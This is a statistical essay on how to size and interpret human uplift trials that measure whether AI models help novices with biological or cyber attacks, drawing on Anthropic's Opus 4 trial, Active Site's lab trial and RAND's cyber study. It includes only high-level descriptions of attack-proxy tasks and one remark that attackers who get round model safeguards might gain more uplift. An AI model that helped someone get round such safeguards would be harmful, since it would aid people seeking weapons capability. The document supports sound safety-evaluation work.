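Since the minimum uplift of concern depends on what would change a decision, planners can ask the people who will make that decision. They might present a series of made-up results in which 10% succeed without the model and 12%, 15%, 20% or 30% succeed with it. For each result, the decision-makers say whether they would release the model as it is, add safeguards or hold it back. The minimum uplift of concern is the uplift at which their answer changes.

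Experts in the field should judge what each trial result would mean for a real attack, because they know how hard the later steps are. They have no special authority over how much risk a company may impose on the public. Decision-makers can then use the experts' answers to choose the minimum uplift of concern.

Righetti shows how to collect such judgements carefully. He paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400, and advised them to spend about five hours on the task. They gave a low and a high estimate for every input, saw the result those estimates implied, and could then give a different final guess. He shared everyone's results and reasons and let people revise their answers. The reviewers had read his estimates first, which probably pulled their answers towards his, as he acknowledges. A larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters avoided this problem by not showing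 them his figures, but that gave them less information to work with.

Planners should keep the individual answers as well as the median. For some of Righetti's inputs, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. A median of 15 points could come from people who all said roughly 15, or from half who said 5 and half who said 25. In the second case, the trial should probably be large enough to detect a 5-point uplift, or the developer should say openly that it overruled the more worried half.

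The wording of the question also matters, because forecasts of what a trial will find, like those made for the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, give the expected uplift rather than the uplift that would matter. A company's executives also have an interest in choosing a threshold that their model will pass, particularly if they have seen the pilot results. Asking before the pilot and including people from outside the company would make the answers more believable.

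### Setting an absolute level

A developer can also leave out the comparison and decide that it will strengthen safeguards if people using the model, or the model alone, reach a certain level. Righetti's test of attack plans works this way. It requires an average of 7 out of 9 from the panel, whatever people without AI would score. (Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in the 2023 study by Mouton and colleagues from which he took the scale.)

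Setting the threshold as an absolute success rate can greatly reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Distinguishing a 15% success rate from a fixed 10% takes 362 participants in total, compared with 1,496 if the trial must measure the 10% in its own control group (one-sided 5% test, 90% power, normal approximation). An absolute threshold also makes sense when the harm depends on how many people can do something, regardless of how they learned to do it.

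But it no longer measures uplift. If 15% of people with the model succeed, the model may have tripled the success rate or made no difference. A developer could restrict a model because the task was easy, or clear one that raised the success rate from 1% to 14%.

Anthropic set several absolute levels when it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and later did the same with benchmarks for Mythos Preview. For two long virology tasks that the model did without human participants, a score below 50% counted as reassuring, a score above 80% counted as concerning, and a score in between meant further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

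Another test used an average expert score of 22.1% as its level. An earlier model had already passed that, so Anthropic could learn little from running the test on a new one. A third test required the model to match or beat experts on 27 of 33 questions. Opus 4 did so on 17, one fewer than its predecessor, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Absolute levels are easy to state, but they go out of date as models improve, and whoever sets one still has to explain why the danger starts at that number, for example at 27 questions rather than 26.

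### Anthropic's 2.8-fold bar

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one such trial across seven AI developers, which Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. That trial is useful here because Anthropic published both a numerical threshold and the result.

Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and people with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4. It said an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep risk acceptable, while fivefold or more would create significant additional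 risk.

Anthropic attributes the two bars to its "threat analysis" but doesn't show the calculation. Elsewhere in the same system card, it says its best estimates of how measured uplift translates into real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model, but it doesn't give the inputs. In the card for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said it keeps some thresholds private because they are sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't tell what rise in harm 2.8 represents.

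If nothing else in the pathway changed and all the risk came from novices, a 2.8-fold uplift would mean 2.8 times the expected harm, which seems like a lot to accept. If graduates accounted for only 19% of the risk, as in Righetti's model, the same uplift would raise total expected harm by about 35%, and a fivefold uplift would raise it by about 77%. Anthropic could have had either case in mind. It also describes written plans as a much weaker stand-in for a real attack, and says it used a similar bar anyway to be conservative. This is reasonable if the AI helps more with planning than with laboratory work, though a gain at one stage can also add to gains at others.

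The averages have margins of "± 13%" for the control and Opus 4 groups and "± 11%" for the Sonnet 4 group. The description of the trial doesn't define the margin. It could be the standard deviation (how much individual scores varied), the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for the average, or the standard error (the typical error in the average). The table gives the 95% interval for each ratio under all three readings, with nine people per group and a normal approximation for the logarithm of the ratio.

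| Meaning of the margin | Interval for Opus 4 (reported ratio 2.53) | Interval for Sonnet 4 (reported ratio 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Even with the narrowest intervals, the trial could not distinguish an uplift of 2.53 from one of 2.8, because a model whose true uplift was exactly 2.8-fold would produce a result of 2.53 or lower about 29% of the time. Showing that an uplift of 2.53 is below 2.8 would take about 260 people per group, if the margin is a standard deviation and the trial uses a one-sided 5% test with 90% power.

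To its credit, Anthropic considered Opus 4's result of 2.53 too close to the bar to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and released the model with them. It also concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar. That conclusion is well supported if the margin is a standard deviation, but on the other two readings the interval for Sonnet 4 includes 2.8. The decision did not rest on nine people alone, because Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including Deloitte's expert testing.

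The outcome measure is a bigger problem than the sample size. A score of 63% is not a success rate. Every participant's plan had a critical failure, so if success means a plan without one, the success rate was zero in every group and there is no ratio to calculate. Zero successes among nine people is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28% (the exact one-sided 95% limit). If the margin is a standard deviation, the 38-point gap is nearly three standard deviations, which is very large by any convention, even though every plan had a critical failure.

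A ratio of average scores also depends on how many easy marks the grading scheme includes. Suppose 10 of the 100 marks were for things that everybody got right. Without them, the scores would be 53 out of 90 and 15 out of 90, and the uplift would be 3.5-fold. Adding 20 marks that everybody earns to the original 100 would lower it to 1.8-fold. The same plans could fall above or below a threshold of 2.8, so a threshold stated as a ratio of scores can't be interpreted without the grading scheme.

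With the control group at 25%, the fivefold bar is out of reach, because the ratio would be only fourfold even if everyone using the model got full marks. Anthropic gives an alternative bar of 0.8 in "raw uplift". If that means the difference between the averages, it is out of reach too, since the model group would have to score 105%. The two upper bars agree only when the control group scores 20% and the model group scores 100%.

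### Ratio or difference

When the control rate is low, a threshold stated as a ratio can differ greatly from one stated in percentage points. The table compares two illustrative thresholds, a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 10 percentage points, using a one-sided 5% test, 90% power, equal groups and the normal approximation.

| Control success rate | Target with a 1.5-fold bar | People per group | Target with a 10-point bar | People per group |
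|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 8,455 | 11% | 95 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,604 | 15% | 153 |
| 10% | 15% | 748 | 20% | 217 |
| 20% | 30% | 320 | 30% | 320 |
| 40% | 60% | 106 | 50% | 423 |

The two bars coincide at a control rate of 20%, and above that the 10-point bar is stricter. At a control rate of 1%, the success rate would have to rise elevenfold, to 11%, to meet the 10-point bar, but only to 1.5% to meet the 1.5-fold bar. (The figure of 95 is rough because the normal approximation works poorly when a group is likely to contain only one success.)

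Whether to use the ratio or the difference depends first on how decision-makers have expressed their limit. If they would accept a certain proportional rise in harm, the ratio follows directly from it. If they would accept a certain number of extra successful attacks, they need the difference, which gives that number when multiplied by the number of attempts. That calculation only works if people succeed at the trial's task about as often as they would at the real one, which is unlikely for a safe proxy. The ratio still applies if the real task is harder, as long as the model multiplies the success rate by the same factor on both tasks.

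An easy proxy task can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because the ratio of success rates with and without the model may be larger on a harder task. Suppose the model multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same amount on every task. If it raises success from 40% to 60% on an easy proxy, the ratio of success rates is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by 2.25. On a hard task with a control rate of 1%, multiplying the odds by 2.25 raises success to 2.2%, a ratio of 2.2.

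Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot that found no uplift. All participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well at basic procedures. When the control group succeeds at nearly everything, a model has little room to improve the results.

The plan should state whether the threshold is a ratio or a difference, because the control group's success rate is a guess until the trial is over. Suppose the planners expect 10% of the control group to succeed and set a target of 15% for the group using the model, which is both a 1.5-fold and a 5-point uplift. In a very large trial, 4% then succeed without the model and 8% with it. The ratio is 2, above the 1.5-fold threshold, but the difference is 4 points, below the 5-point threshold. A developer that had written down only "15%" could choose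 whichever conclusion it preferred.

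## Calculating how many novices a trial needs

Besides a target difference, planners need the control group's success rate, which nobody knows for a hard task until people have tried it. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, badly misjudged this rate when planning the largest laboratory trial of novice uplift so far. It calculated that it needed 75 people per group and recruited slightly more, but so few participants finished the task that the main result did little to show whether AI helps novices.

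### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, is the full report of the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that used harmless substitutes and together stood in for making a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve in each task but not how to do it.

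The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

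To count as a success on the main outcome, a participant had to complete all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The planners combined success rates for each task from pilot simulations, and assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would be more likely to produce the virus (a correlation of 0.4). They predicted that 18.8% of participants would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them.

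Putting those rates into the formula from the first section, with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, gives:

$$n=\frac{\left[1.645\sqrt{2(0.296)(0.704)}+1.282\sqrt{0.153+0.241}\right]^2}{0.216^2}=\frac{3.48}{0.0467}\approx 75$$

That matches the published figure of about 75 per group, or 150 in all. The planners aimed for 160 to allow for dropouts, but enrolled 153.

The planners' figure of 40.4% for the group with models is slightly too high. Combining the task rates with the stated correlation gives 39.4%, although it does reproduce their 18.8% for the control group. The difference may come from how they ran their simulation. Using 39.4% raises the number of novices needed from 75 to 82 per group.

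A bigger problem is that 21.6 points was the uplift the planners expected. Hong and colleagues do not derive it from a level of concern, and they note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, used a gain of 10 points in his risk model. With that as the minimum uplift of concern, and the same control rate, test, power and approximation, the planners would have needed 309 people per group, about four times as many.

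### What happened

| Task | Pilot, without models | Pilot, with models | Trial, without models | Trial, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nine people finished all three tasks, five without the models and four with them. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the interval runs from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9.

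The pilot's forecast for growing cells without a model was almost exactly right. But it predicted that 58.5% of the control group would succeed at assembling DNA, and only 18.4% did. Because participants had to pass every task, this one error made the forecast for the main outcome badly wrong.

Transcripts from the trial help explain why the models didn't do more for DNA assembly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues analysed them for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave correct advice on points that the 2025 models had got wrong. A repeat trial might therefore find a larger uplift, but the control group's 6.6% would still be a good starting point for planning one, because that group had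 no models.

The planners had registered a z-test, but it relies on the normal approximation, which was unsuitable with so few successes. Before learning who was in which group, they switched to Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the successes could have fallen between the two groups by chance.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the 6.6% success rate they observed in the control group, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds ratio is the odds of success with the model divided by the odds without it, so these ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with the model. The trial would therefore probably have missed a near-doubling of the success rate.

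These figures seem too high. The normal approximation gives power of about 33% and 67%, and Fisher's test, which is stricter still, gives roughly 24% and 59%. Power calculations done after a trial are often worthless because people plug in the observed effect, which only restates the result. This one is more useful because it takes only the control rate from the data and finds the power to detect effects of a chosen size.

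### How the control success rate drives the sample

The next table shows how many people each group needs for two targets: a doubling of the success rate and a rise of 15 percentage points. It assumes equal groups, a one-sided 5% test and 90% power. The 3% row and both targets are illustrative. The other rows use Active Site's result for the full sequence, the median outside forecast of that result, the pilot's prediction, and the result for growing cells.

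| Control success rate | To detect a doubling: normal approximation | To detect a doubling: corrected for Fisher's test | To detect 15 points: normal approximation | To detect 15 points: corrected for Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 816 | 882 | 70 | 83 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 349 | 379 | 91 | 104 |
| 12% (forecast) | 174 | 190 | 118 | 131 |
| 18.8% (pilot) | 97 | 107 | 146 | 159 |
| 55.3% (growing cells) | Impossible | Impossible | 176 | 190 |

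A lower control rate makes a doubling much harder to detect and a 15-point rise easier, as with the 1.5-fold and 10-point bars in the previous section. At all four of the lower rates, detecting a doubling takes between 18 and 25 successes in the control group, however many people are needed to produce them, and Active Site's control group had five.

The 15-point column lists few novices at a control rate of 3% only because a 15-point uplift is then a sixfold increase, from 3% to 18%. A trial of that size would be too small to reliably detect a doubling, so the low number is not a good reason for a developer worried by a doubling to choose a very hard task.

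The normal approximation is weak at low rates because a success rate based on four or five people can only move in jumps. One more success in a group of 76 changes the rate by 1.3 points. The corrected columns allow for this with a standard adjustment:

$$n'=\frac{n}{4}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{n\,(p_M-p_C)}}\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the uncorrected number per group and *n*′ the corrected one. For Active Site's original target, the correction raises the number per group from 75 to 84, so 153 people in total would have given slightly less than 90% power with Fisher's test even if the pilot had been accurate. The correction is approximate, so when planners expect fewer than about ten successes in a group, they should simulate the trial thousands of times, apply the test they intend to use, and count how often it detects the uplift.

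### Would better forecasts have helped?

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the trial's outcome that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the outcome was known. Active Site first contacted the institute in August 2025, when the trial was already running, so the forecasts came too late to affect its size. But another team could collect such forecasts before setting its trial's size, and doing so would have made a difference here.

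| Source of the prediction | Without models | With models | People per group | Power with Active Site's 153 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 | 91% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 118 | 76% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 281 | 45% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 388 | 36% |

(One-sided 5% test, normal approximation, and 90% power for the number of people per group.)

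Every group overestimated both the control rate and the uplift. The superforecasters came closest, and a planner who used their forecasts would have recruited nearly four times as many people as Active Site planned for. The virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, perhaps because they find it hard to remember being novices. The forecasting groups were small and this was only one trial, so the result doesn't prove that planners should ask superforecasters instead of virologists.

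These forecasts give only the expected uplift. Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, given various hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. These estimates are more useful for choosing a target. The median rose from 0.3% to 0.7% for a result in which 5% succeeded without models and 25% with them.

A decision-maker who would act on a doubling of outbreak risk could take that 20-point gain as the minimum uplift of concern. Detecting it requires only 53 people per group, and Active Site's trial had about 97% power to detect it (same test and approximation). The trial was therefore big enough for this question, though much too small for another reasonable one. The estimates linking the gain to a doubling of risk are opinions about a hypothetical trial, and a fivefold gain in laboratory skill could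 easily do more than double the risk. Still, they connect a trial result to a harm, which Active Site's pilot could not do.

After seeing the real result, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A trial designed to detect a rise from a control rate of 6.6% to the 11% forecast for 2030 would need 709 people per group. Given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about newer models, the forecasters may have overcorrected.

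### The same problem in a cyber trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people with limited skills carry out cyberattacks, and RAND's study ran into a similar floor (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted practice challenges that included three attack chains, each a series of steps covering an operation from start to finish. Half of the participants had AI tools.

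On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points from AI and more technical participants gained 5. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI.

RAND's summary of the trial gives neither a target difference nor a power calculation, but a rough one is easy to make. If the participants were split evenly between novices and technical people, there were about 39 people in each group at each skill level. Suppose 20% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain. With a one-sided 5% test and the normal approximation, the trial then had about a 54% chance of detecting an 18-point uplift. Reaching 90% power would have taken 107 novices per group, and with 39 the minimum detectable uplift was about 31 points. (The split and the 20% are illustrative.)

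The comparison between skill levels is even less certain. RAND suggests that AI may help novices more, but describes its evidence as limited. If 40% of the technical people finished without AI and 45% with it (also illustrative), the typical error in the gap between the two uplifts would be about 15 points, which is larger than the observed gap of 13. A developer that wants to know whether a model helps novices more than professionals needs to size the trial for that question, which takes far more people than showing that it helps either group.

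For the harder chains, extra participants would have helped little. If 1% of the control group finishes, a trial with 78 people per group has 90% power only if the rate with AI reaches nearly 13%. This approximation is poor at such low rates, but in practice a trial can't measure a moderate improvement on a task that nobody finishes.

Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, though this was not significant either. Comparing speed only among finishers can mislead, because people who finish only thanks to AI may be weaker than the other finishers. The tools refused some requests from half of the people who had them, so the trial measured uplift from models with at least some of their safeguards working. The result may understate the uplift available to an attacker who knows how to get round those safeguards.

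The floor disappeared within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which lets a model carry out tasks on a computer by itself. With simple instructions and little supervision, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. This tested the software rather than people, but it changes the uplift that planners of a future trial should expect. If all four novices with such a tool could finish and none of four without it could, Fisher's one-sided test would give a p-value of 0.014, so eight people would be enough to show some uplift. Planners who based their expected uplift on the 2025 trial would recruit hundreds.

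### When a few people are enough

Zhang and colleagues' study of biology tasks done on a computer found the large effect mentioned earlier, a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with only 57 participants. Ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work.

Those ten people had backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months they switched between working with models and working without them, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks either with models or without them, and most did a single task. The study had eight sets of tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Experts had also attempted four of the sets using only the internet, and novices with models beat them on three.

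The large effect is much of the reason so few people were needed. A trial that compares average scores in two groups needs 69 people per group to detect a gain of half a standard deviation, but only 8 per group to detect a gain of one and a half (one-sided 5% test, 90% power, normal approximation). Scores also provide more information than a single pass or fail, and having many answers from each person reduces the influence of any one lucky guess.

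But asking ten people many questions doesn't replace recruiting more people. If those ten happened to be unusually good with chatbots, more questions wouldn't correct for it. The study also alternated the written-task group between conditions in a fixed order instead of at random. All participants knew when they had a model, which might have affected how hard they tried.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both biology studies, argues that Active Site tested physical execution, while Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge and reasoning. An uplift measured on one kind of task is therefore a bad guide to the uplift on another. If a trial assumed a 4.16-fold gain over Active Site's control rate of 6.6%, its target would be about 27% and it would need 54 people per group. But when Active Site pooled all its data, it estimated an uplift of only about 1.4-fold for a typical laboratory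 task. Detecting that uplift from the same control rate would take more than 1,600 people per group.

### Giving credit for partial progress

That 1.4-fold estimate came from an analysis the researchers added after seeing how few people had finished. They pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild prior assumptions, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, and whether its upper end is reassuring is a separate question.

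They also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and the probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who reaches step four must already have passed step three. Still, this analysis showed a pattern that the main outcome did not show.

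The gain in power from this kind of scoring can be very large. For an outcome with ordered steps, a standard formula for the number of people per group is:

$$n=\frac{6\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\ln OR)^2\left(1-\sum_k \bar{p}_k^{\,3}\right)}$$

*OR* is the odds ratio for getting past any given step, and *p̄*<sub>k</sub> is the share of all participants whose furthest point is step *k*. The sum is close to 1 when nearly everyone stops at the same step, which makes *n* large, and it is small when participants are spread across the steps.

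If 6.6% of controls pass and the rest fail, detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes 415 people per group by this formula. If participants instead end up spread evenly over five steps, it takes 112, about a quarter as many, because partial progress now provides information too. Both figures are illustrative and assume a one-sided 5% test with 90% power.

The formula assumes that the model helps equally at every step, but Active Site's data give a reason to doubt this. People with models first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner than the control group did, but they requested the right materials at about the same rate. A scale that gives a point for any request would therefore show progress from using the models that a scale counting only correct requests would not. The control group was ahead at only one step, the last one in that task.

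Capability thresholds are about people who make a weapon, or are significantly helped to make one, not people who get further before giving up. Partial progress matters if those people would finish with more time. A pilot can partly test this by following some participants for longer and measuring what share of those who reach each step go on to complete the task. Without that evidence, planners should keep completion as the main outcome and use partial credit to help explain the result. If completion is too rare to study, they can make a late step the main outcome, as long as they set the minimum uplift of concern for that step in advance.

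If a threshold requires only "help", measuring speed is another way to get more information from each participant. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, with a 95% interval from one to eleven days, although the difference in how many succeeded narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Choosing the number in practice

Planners should first test the task on people without the model, because the required sample size depends heavily on the control group's success rate, and a small pilot estimates that rate poorly. If 4 of 20 people succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 8% to 42%. Detecting a doubling would take 281 people per group at the bottom of that range and 21 at the top. If 20 of 100 succeed, the interval narrows to between 13% and 29%, and the required sample to between 49 and 153 people per group. These figures are illustrative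 and assume a one-sided 5% test, 90% power and the normal approximation. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials.

The pilot also shows whether the task is too hard or too easy. To detect an odds ratio of 2, a trial needs about 440 people per group when 6.6% of the control group succeeds, 144 when 40% does, and 537 when 90% does. A control group success rate between a quarter and a half is a good target if the threat allows it. Planners can raise the rate by giving people more time or by testing one stage instead of three, but the task shouldn't become so easy that it no longer resembles the obstacle an attacker would face. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. These are likely to be the hard steps.

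Dropouts raise the number of participants a trial needs by more than planners tend to assume. Active Site allowed for losing about 6% of its participants, but 25 of the 153, or 16%, left early or missed too many sessions. The usual correction divides the required number by the share who stay, which raises 75 people per group to 90. This is enough only if researchers can ignore everyone who left, which isn't safe because people without a model may leave when they are getting nowhere. Active Site's main analysis therefore kept everyone in their original group and counted people who left without finishing as failures. This lowers both groups' success rates and shrinks the gap between them. If the pilot's rates applied only to those who stayed, the trial would have needed 96 people per group.

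A trial that recruits in waves can correct a wrong guess about the success rate. After the first wave, someone counts all the successes without seeing which group they came from. Active Site's planners expected a combined rate of 29.6%, but the final rate was 5.9%. If the trial is meant to detect a doubling, a combined rate of 5.9% implies about 3.9% without the model and 7.8% with it, so the trial would need 615 people per group. Because whoever resizes the trial hasn't seen the uplift, they can't be accused of adding participants until the result looks right, and the false-alarm rate hardly changes.

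Active Site couldn't have done this easily, because it assigned all its participants at once and they worked side by side for the same eight weeks. Splitting them into two waves would have taken longer, and the models would have changed in between. Models changed during the trial anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new one that participants were allowed to use. If researchers learn after 75 participants that a trial needs 1,230, they might also need to stop, or give the remaining participants a more manageable task and openly treat it as a new trial.

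Before the trial starts, planners should publish a table showing the power of their chosen sample size at several control success rates, so that funders can see it before paying for the laboratory work. Active Site's 153 participants gave about 83% power to detect a doubling of the success rate at the pilot's control rate of 18.8%, 61% at the forecasters' 12%, and 39% at the actual 6.6% (one-sided 5% test, normal approximation).

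## Showing that uplift is below the level of concern

Active Site's trial had about 39% power to detect a doubling of the success rate, so it would miss a real doubling about three times in five. Researchers would then report "no significant difference", which may only mean that the trial was too small, even though it sounds like good news about the model.

Researchers are more likely to miss a real uplift in a smaller trial. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10% to 20% (illustrative rates). Researchers with 217 people per group would miss the uplift 10% of the time, and researchers with 25 per group would miss it about 75% of the time (one-sided 5% test, normal approximation). If a developer treated every such failure as evidence of safety, the easiest way to make its model look safe would be to recruit very few people.

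RAND's early study of attack planning drew a stronger conclusion than its evidence supported. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recounts that RAND compared 15 small teams, found no significant difference between those with and without chatbots, and concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He points out that the same gap in scores could have been significant with more participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes its inconclusive result more carefully, as consistent with uplift that would take more participants to measure.

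### How a rule-out test works

A rule-out test starts from the assumption that the uplift is large enough to worry about, and the researchers have to show otherwise. Before the trial, they set the rule-out margin at the minimum uplift of concern. If the upper confidence limit on the uplift isn't below that margin, the developer can't claim to have shown that the model is safe, even if the two groups performed almost identically.

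Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority trial and use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2016), covers the use of these trials as evidence that a drug works. The European regulator (EMA) tells companies to fix the margin, the largest acceptable difference, in the protocol and requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of it. In a misuse trial, only the upper end of the interval matters, because a model that makes attackers worse at their task is not a problem.

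The standard formula for the number of people per group, using the normal approximation and equal groups, is:

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_C(1-p_C)+p_M(1-p_M)\right]}{(\Delta-\delta)^2}$$

Here Δ is the margin and δ is the true uplift, *p*<sub>M</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub>. The error rate α is now the chance of clearing a model whose true uplift equals the margin, and β is now the chance of failing to clear one whose true uplift is only δ.

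If the control rate is Active Site's 6.6% and the model gives no uplift, each group contributes 0.066 × 0.934, or 0.0616, so the bracket is 0.1233. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, the squared sum of the *z* values is 8.56, so the numerator is 1.056. Dividing by 0.15² gives 47 people per group for a margin of 15 points. A margin of 6.6 points, which would mean doubling the control rate, requires 243 people per group.

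With 47 people per group, the upper limit lies about 8.4 points above the observed gap. The researchers can therefore show that uplift is below the level of concern only if the observed gap is less than about 6.5 points, which will happen 90% of the time if the true uplift is zero. This approximation is rough because a control group of that size would produce only about three successes. The EMA's stricter standard, equivalent to a one-sided 2.5% test, raises the two group sizes to 58 and 298.

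It is much harder to show that a model's uplift is below the margin when the model gives some help than when it gives none. The table uses the same control rate, test, power and approximation.

| True uplift | People per group, 15-point margin | People per group, 6.6-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 243 |
| 2 points | 72 | 568 |
| 3.3 points | 95 | 1,187 |
| 5 points | 141 | 5,493 |
| 10 points | 686 | Impossible, as the uplift is above the margin |

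The expected uplift is the right value for δ here. Planners who assume zero to get the smallest trial will probably be disappointed, since most capable models help people at least a little. The margin should stay at the value based on the judgement about harm. Raising it from 6.6 points to 15 makes the trial far cheaper, but at this control rate it also means tolerating more than a tripling of the success rate.

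An uplift can be statistically significant and still be below the level of concern. For example, if the confidence interval runs from 1 to 5 points and the margin set as the level of concern is 10, the model helps, but by too little to exceed that margin. YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy, describes the same situation in drug trials, where a treatment can be statistically inferior by an amount that doesn't matter to patients.

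Planners need more people if they state the margin as a ratio rather than in percentage points, because the control rate is itself uncertain. With a 6.6% control rate and no true uplift, ruling out a doubling takes about 505 people per group, compared with 243 for ruling out an increase of 6.6 points (same test and power, with the normal approximation applied to the logarithm of the ratio).

Careless work also makes a dangerous model easier to clear in a rule-out trial. If control participants secretly use a chatbot, or people in the model group barely use theirs, the gap between the groups shrinks. In an ordinary trial, a smaller gap makes uplift harder to find, so a positive result is still believable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of Active Site's 76 control participants admitted occasional use of AI, though excluding them changed none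 of the conclusions.

Dropouts had a larger effect. Among everyone enrolled, the model group was 13.5 points ahead at growing cells, narrowly missing statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was 17 points and significant. People who drop out aren't a random sample, so the second figure isn't automatically better, but a model should pass on both before anyone calls it safe.

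### Which mistake costs more

Medical researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% or 20% chance of a miss, which guards most against putting patients on a useless treatment. In a misuse trial, a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm because it could mean releasing a model that helps somebody start an epidemic.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should "invert the usual priorities". They recommend a 5% false-alarm rate and at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern. But 95% power means a 5% chance of missing that effect, which makes the two error rates equal rather than inverting the priorities. Their example of the smallest effect of concern, a fivefold uplift, also seems high.

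With 95% power, any non-significant result also rules out the target uplift. A result misses significance in a one-sided 5% test when the observed gap is less than 1.645 standard errors (the typical error in the gap). The upper confidence limit is 1.645 standard errors above the observed gap, so it can be at most 3.29 standard errors, which is almost exactly the target uplift at this power. At 80% power, the target is only about 2.5 standard errors, so a non-significant result may fail to rule out uplifts well above it. When the target is a rise from 10% to 20%, moving from 90% to 95% power increases the number of people needed per group from 217 to 274.

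Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to back any claim of safety with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within bounds set beforehand. A rule-out test checks only the upper bound.

When the evidence is unclear, the developer proceeds as if there were no uplift after an ordinary trial, but as if there were uplift after a rule-out trial. Small trials are more likely to give unclear evidence, so they favour release under the first design and restriction under the second. The choice between these designs matters more than whether the test uses a 5% or 2.5% significance level.

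The case against always using a rule-out test is that it would restrict many harmless models. With Active Site's sample size and control rate, a model that gave no uplift would have had only about a 50% chance of passing a 6.6-point margin. Developers also usually have several kinds of threat to test, and a harmless model with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent trials has only a 66% chance of passing them all.

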